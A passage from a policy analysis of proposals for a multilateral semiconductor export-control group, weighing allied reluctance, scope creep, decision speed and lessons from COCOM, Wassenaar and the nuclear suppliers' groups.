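| Licence waiver | Countries with equivalent controls | Each government, but Washington judges equivalence | Quantum items, some chip technology, metal printing | Ineligibility for the waiver |

### Would allies have to choose sides?

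Lind and Mastanduno accept in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that a formal group could harmonise controls and improve enforcement. They still advise against one, because joining would look like choosing the United States over China. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are four of the six members that Just Security proposes. Even in 1949, when the threat was greater and the trade much smaller, many governments were reluctant to take sides openly, which is why COCOM was informal and secretive. If South Korea declined to join, Washington might sanction its companies, creating a new dispute between allies.

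Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, also doubted that a new group could have support as broad or rules as strict as COCOM's. They pointed out that chip companies use their Chinese revenue to pay for research. The think tank CEPA describes Germany as sceptical of the trade-offs that close alignment would require, and warns Washington against coercing allies.

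Just Security replies that common controls would protect allies' sovereignty. In April 2026 China issued regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating there from complying with what it considers improper extraterritorial rules. ASML could then face conflicting orders from Washington and Beijing. If the Dutch government adopted the control itself, ASML would be obeying Dutch law, and China could no longer use those regulations against it. This is a good legal answer, but China has other ways to retaliate, such as blocking chip exports, as it did to Nexperia's customers.

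Allies have to choose even without a formal group. The December 2024 rule already restricted South Korean tools and memory chips, and the MATCH Act would set a deadline for all allies. Lind and Mastanduno's objection therefore counts more against a public alliance than against the licence waiver, because a country can adopt a worldwide licence requirement for quantum parts without mentioning China.

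### Would the list keep growing?

They also object that a formal group would tempt Washington to use controls for purposes beyond security. They cite Wolf and Weinstein's plans to cover human rights and supply chains, and argue that members find it harder to agree on controls as these move further from military goods.

Wolf and Weinstein had anticipated part of this. They said the group must not become a tool of protectionism, and thought that with a clear mandate its members could draw the line. But they listed where that line should be among their unanswered questions.

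A group for a single sector may be less safe than it sounds. Just Security wants its group to slow China's production of ordinary chips for cars and refrigerators as well as advanced ones. It expects China to pass Taiwan as the leading producer of ordinary chips by 2027. Dependence on Chinese chips could be dangerous, but trying to slow production of ordinary chips would take the group well beyond AI and weapons.

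COCOM's record is somewhat reassuring, because its members' vetoes helped keep the common list shorter than Washington wanted. American controls have also grown a great deal since 2022 without any group. A formal group might limit the list if allies could block additions, but probably not if Washington judged everyone else's controls.

### Could it act fast enough?

Reinsch complains that Wassenaar makes decisions at only one meeting a year. A chip group that worked the same way would fall behind the industry. Even three governments took most of a year to align their controls after October 2022.

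Lind and Mastanduno's evidence on speed partly supports a formal group. COCOM's decisions applied to all members at once. The United States now negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile machines. A group could prevent this stockpiling if its members agreed on the details privately and announced their controls on the same day, but their laws would have to allow them to act that quickly.

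A small group would reach consensus more easily. If each member had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to a new item, a group of six would accept it about 74 per cent of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). The figure would be 42 per cent for COCOM's 17 members and 12 per cent for Wassenaar's 42.

Real objections don't arise by chance, however. France blocked full-scope safeguards when the London group had only seven members. In a chip group, the Netherlands and Japan would have vetoes, and their toolmakers have large Chinese sales to protect. The group could let any member block additions to the control list but not removals, as the National Academies' panel once suggested for COCOM. That would make it easier to drop outdated controls but no easier to adopt new ones.

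### What the nuclear groups had

The Zangger Committee only had to interpret a duty that a treaty had already set, whereas chip suppliers would first have to agree whether to restrict a sale at all. Nuclear buyers could also qualify by accepting inspections, but China had no comparable way to qualify for advanced chips.

A named target can still get better terms if its politics change. Ford recounts how COCOM gave China its own category in 1980 and relaxed its rules for China again in 1983, when the West valued the country as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. But these concessions rewarded strategic alignment, and Beijing could not earn them today by opening a data centre to inspectors.

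Rival powers also cooperated in the nuclear groups. Washington and Moscow drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Ford thinks great powers may still share this interest, so he expects the nuclear groups to outlast Wassenaar's usefulness. A chip group, by contrast, would target China while China was becoming a supplier itself. Chinese toolmakers could sell to anyone, and the group would control less of the market as their machines improved.

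The nuclear groups didn't name a target, which made it easier for countries with different foreign policies to join. Wassenaar copied this approach. Ford regards that as a weakness, because members can't agree to refuse China anything if the group can't name it. But not naming a target also let Japan and the Netherlands impose export controls in 2023. The September 2024 rule also applies worldwide, so governments can control the same goods while disagreeing about China.

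A chip group's main advantage would be that it needed few suppliers. Unlike the nuclear groups, it could work without Russia and China, because six friendly governments could cover nearly all the most advanced chipmaking tools. Reinsch warns that this may not hold for other technologies, which can have many more producers. The group would also need help from trading hubs, but they might not have to join. Ford notes that Singapore, Austria and several others tracked COCOM goods and helped enforce its restrictions without being members.

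### Starting with a unilateral rule

The United States can act without waiting for a suppliers' group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the safeguards condition in the 1978 US nuclear law 14 years later. After the United States imposed chip controls in October 2022, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan agreed to similar ones within months, as Reinsch recalls.

A unilateral rule can also stop foreign suppliers from replacing the blocked sales until allies adopt similar controls. Washington can then exempt the allies that match its rule, as it has done since 2023. Wolf and Weinstein's offer to members works much like this. But allies may see the initial rule as coercion and never trust the offer of an exemption, which is roughly how European governments reacted to the pipeline sanctions.

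Matching an American rule also gives an ally no say over what Washington does next. The Netherlands had no vote when the United States decided in January 2026 to license H200 chips for China, whereas COCOM's members could veto American sales of embargoed goods. None of the proposals clearly offers allies that power. Wolf and Weinstein come closest because they would require members to harmonise their licensing policies, but they do not say whether other members could block an American sale.
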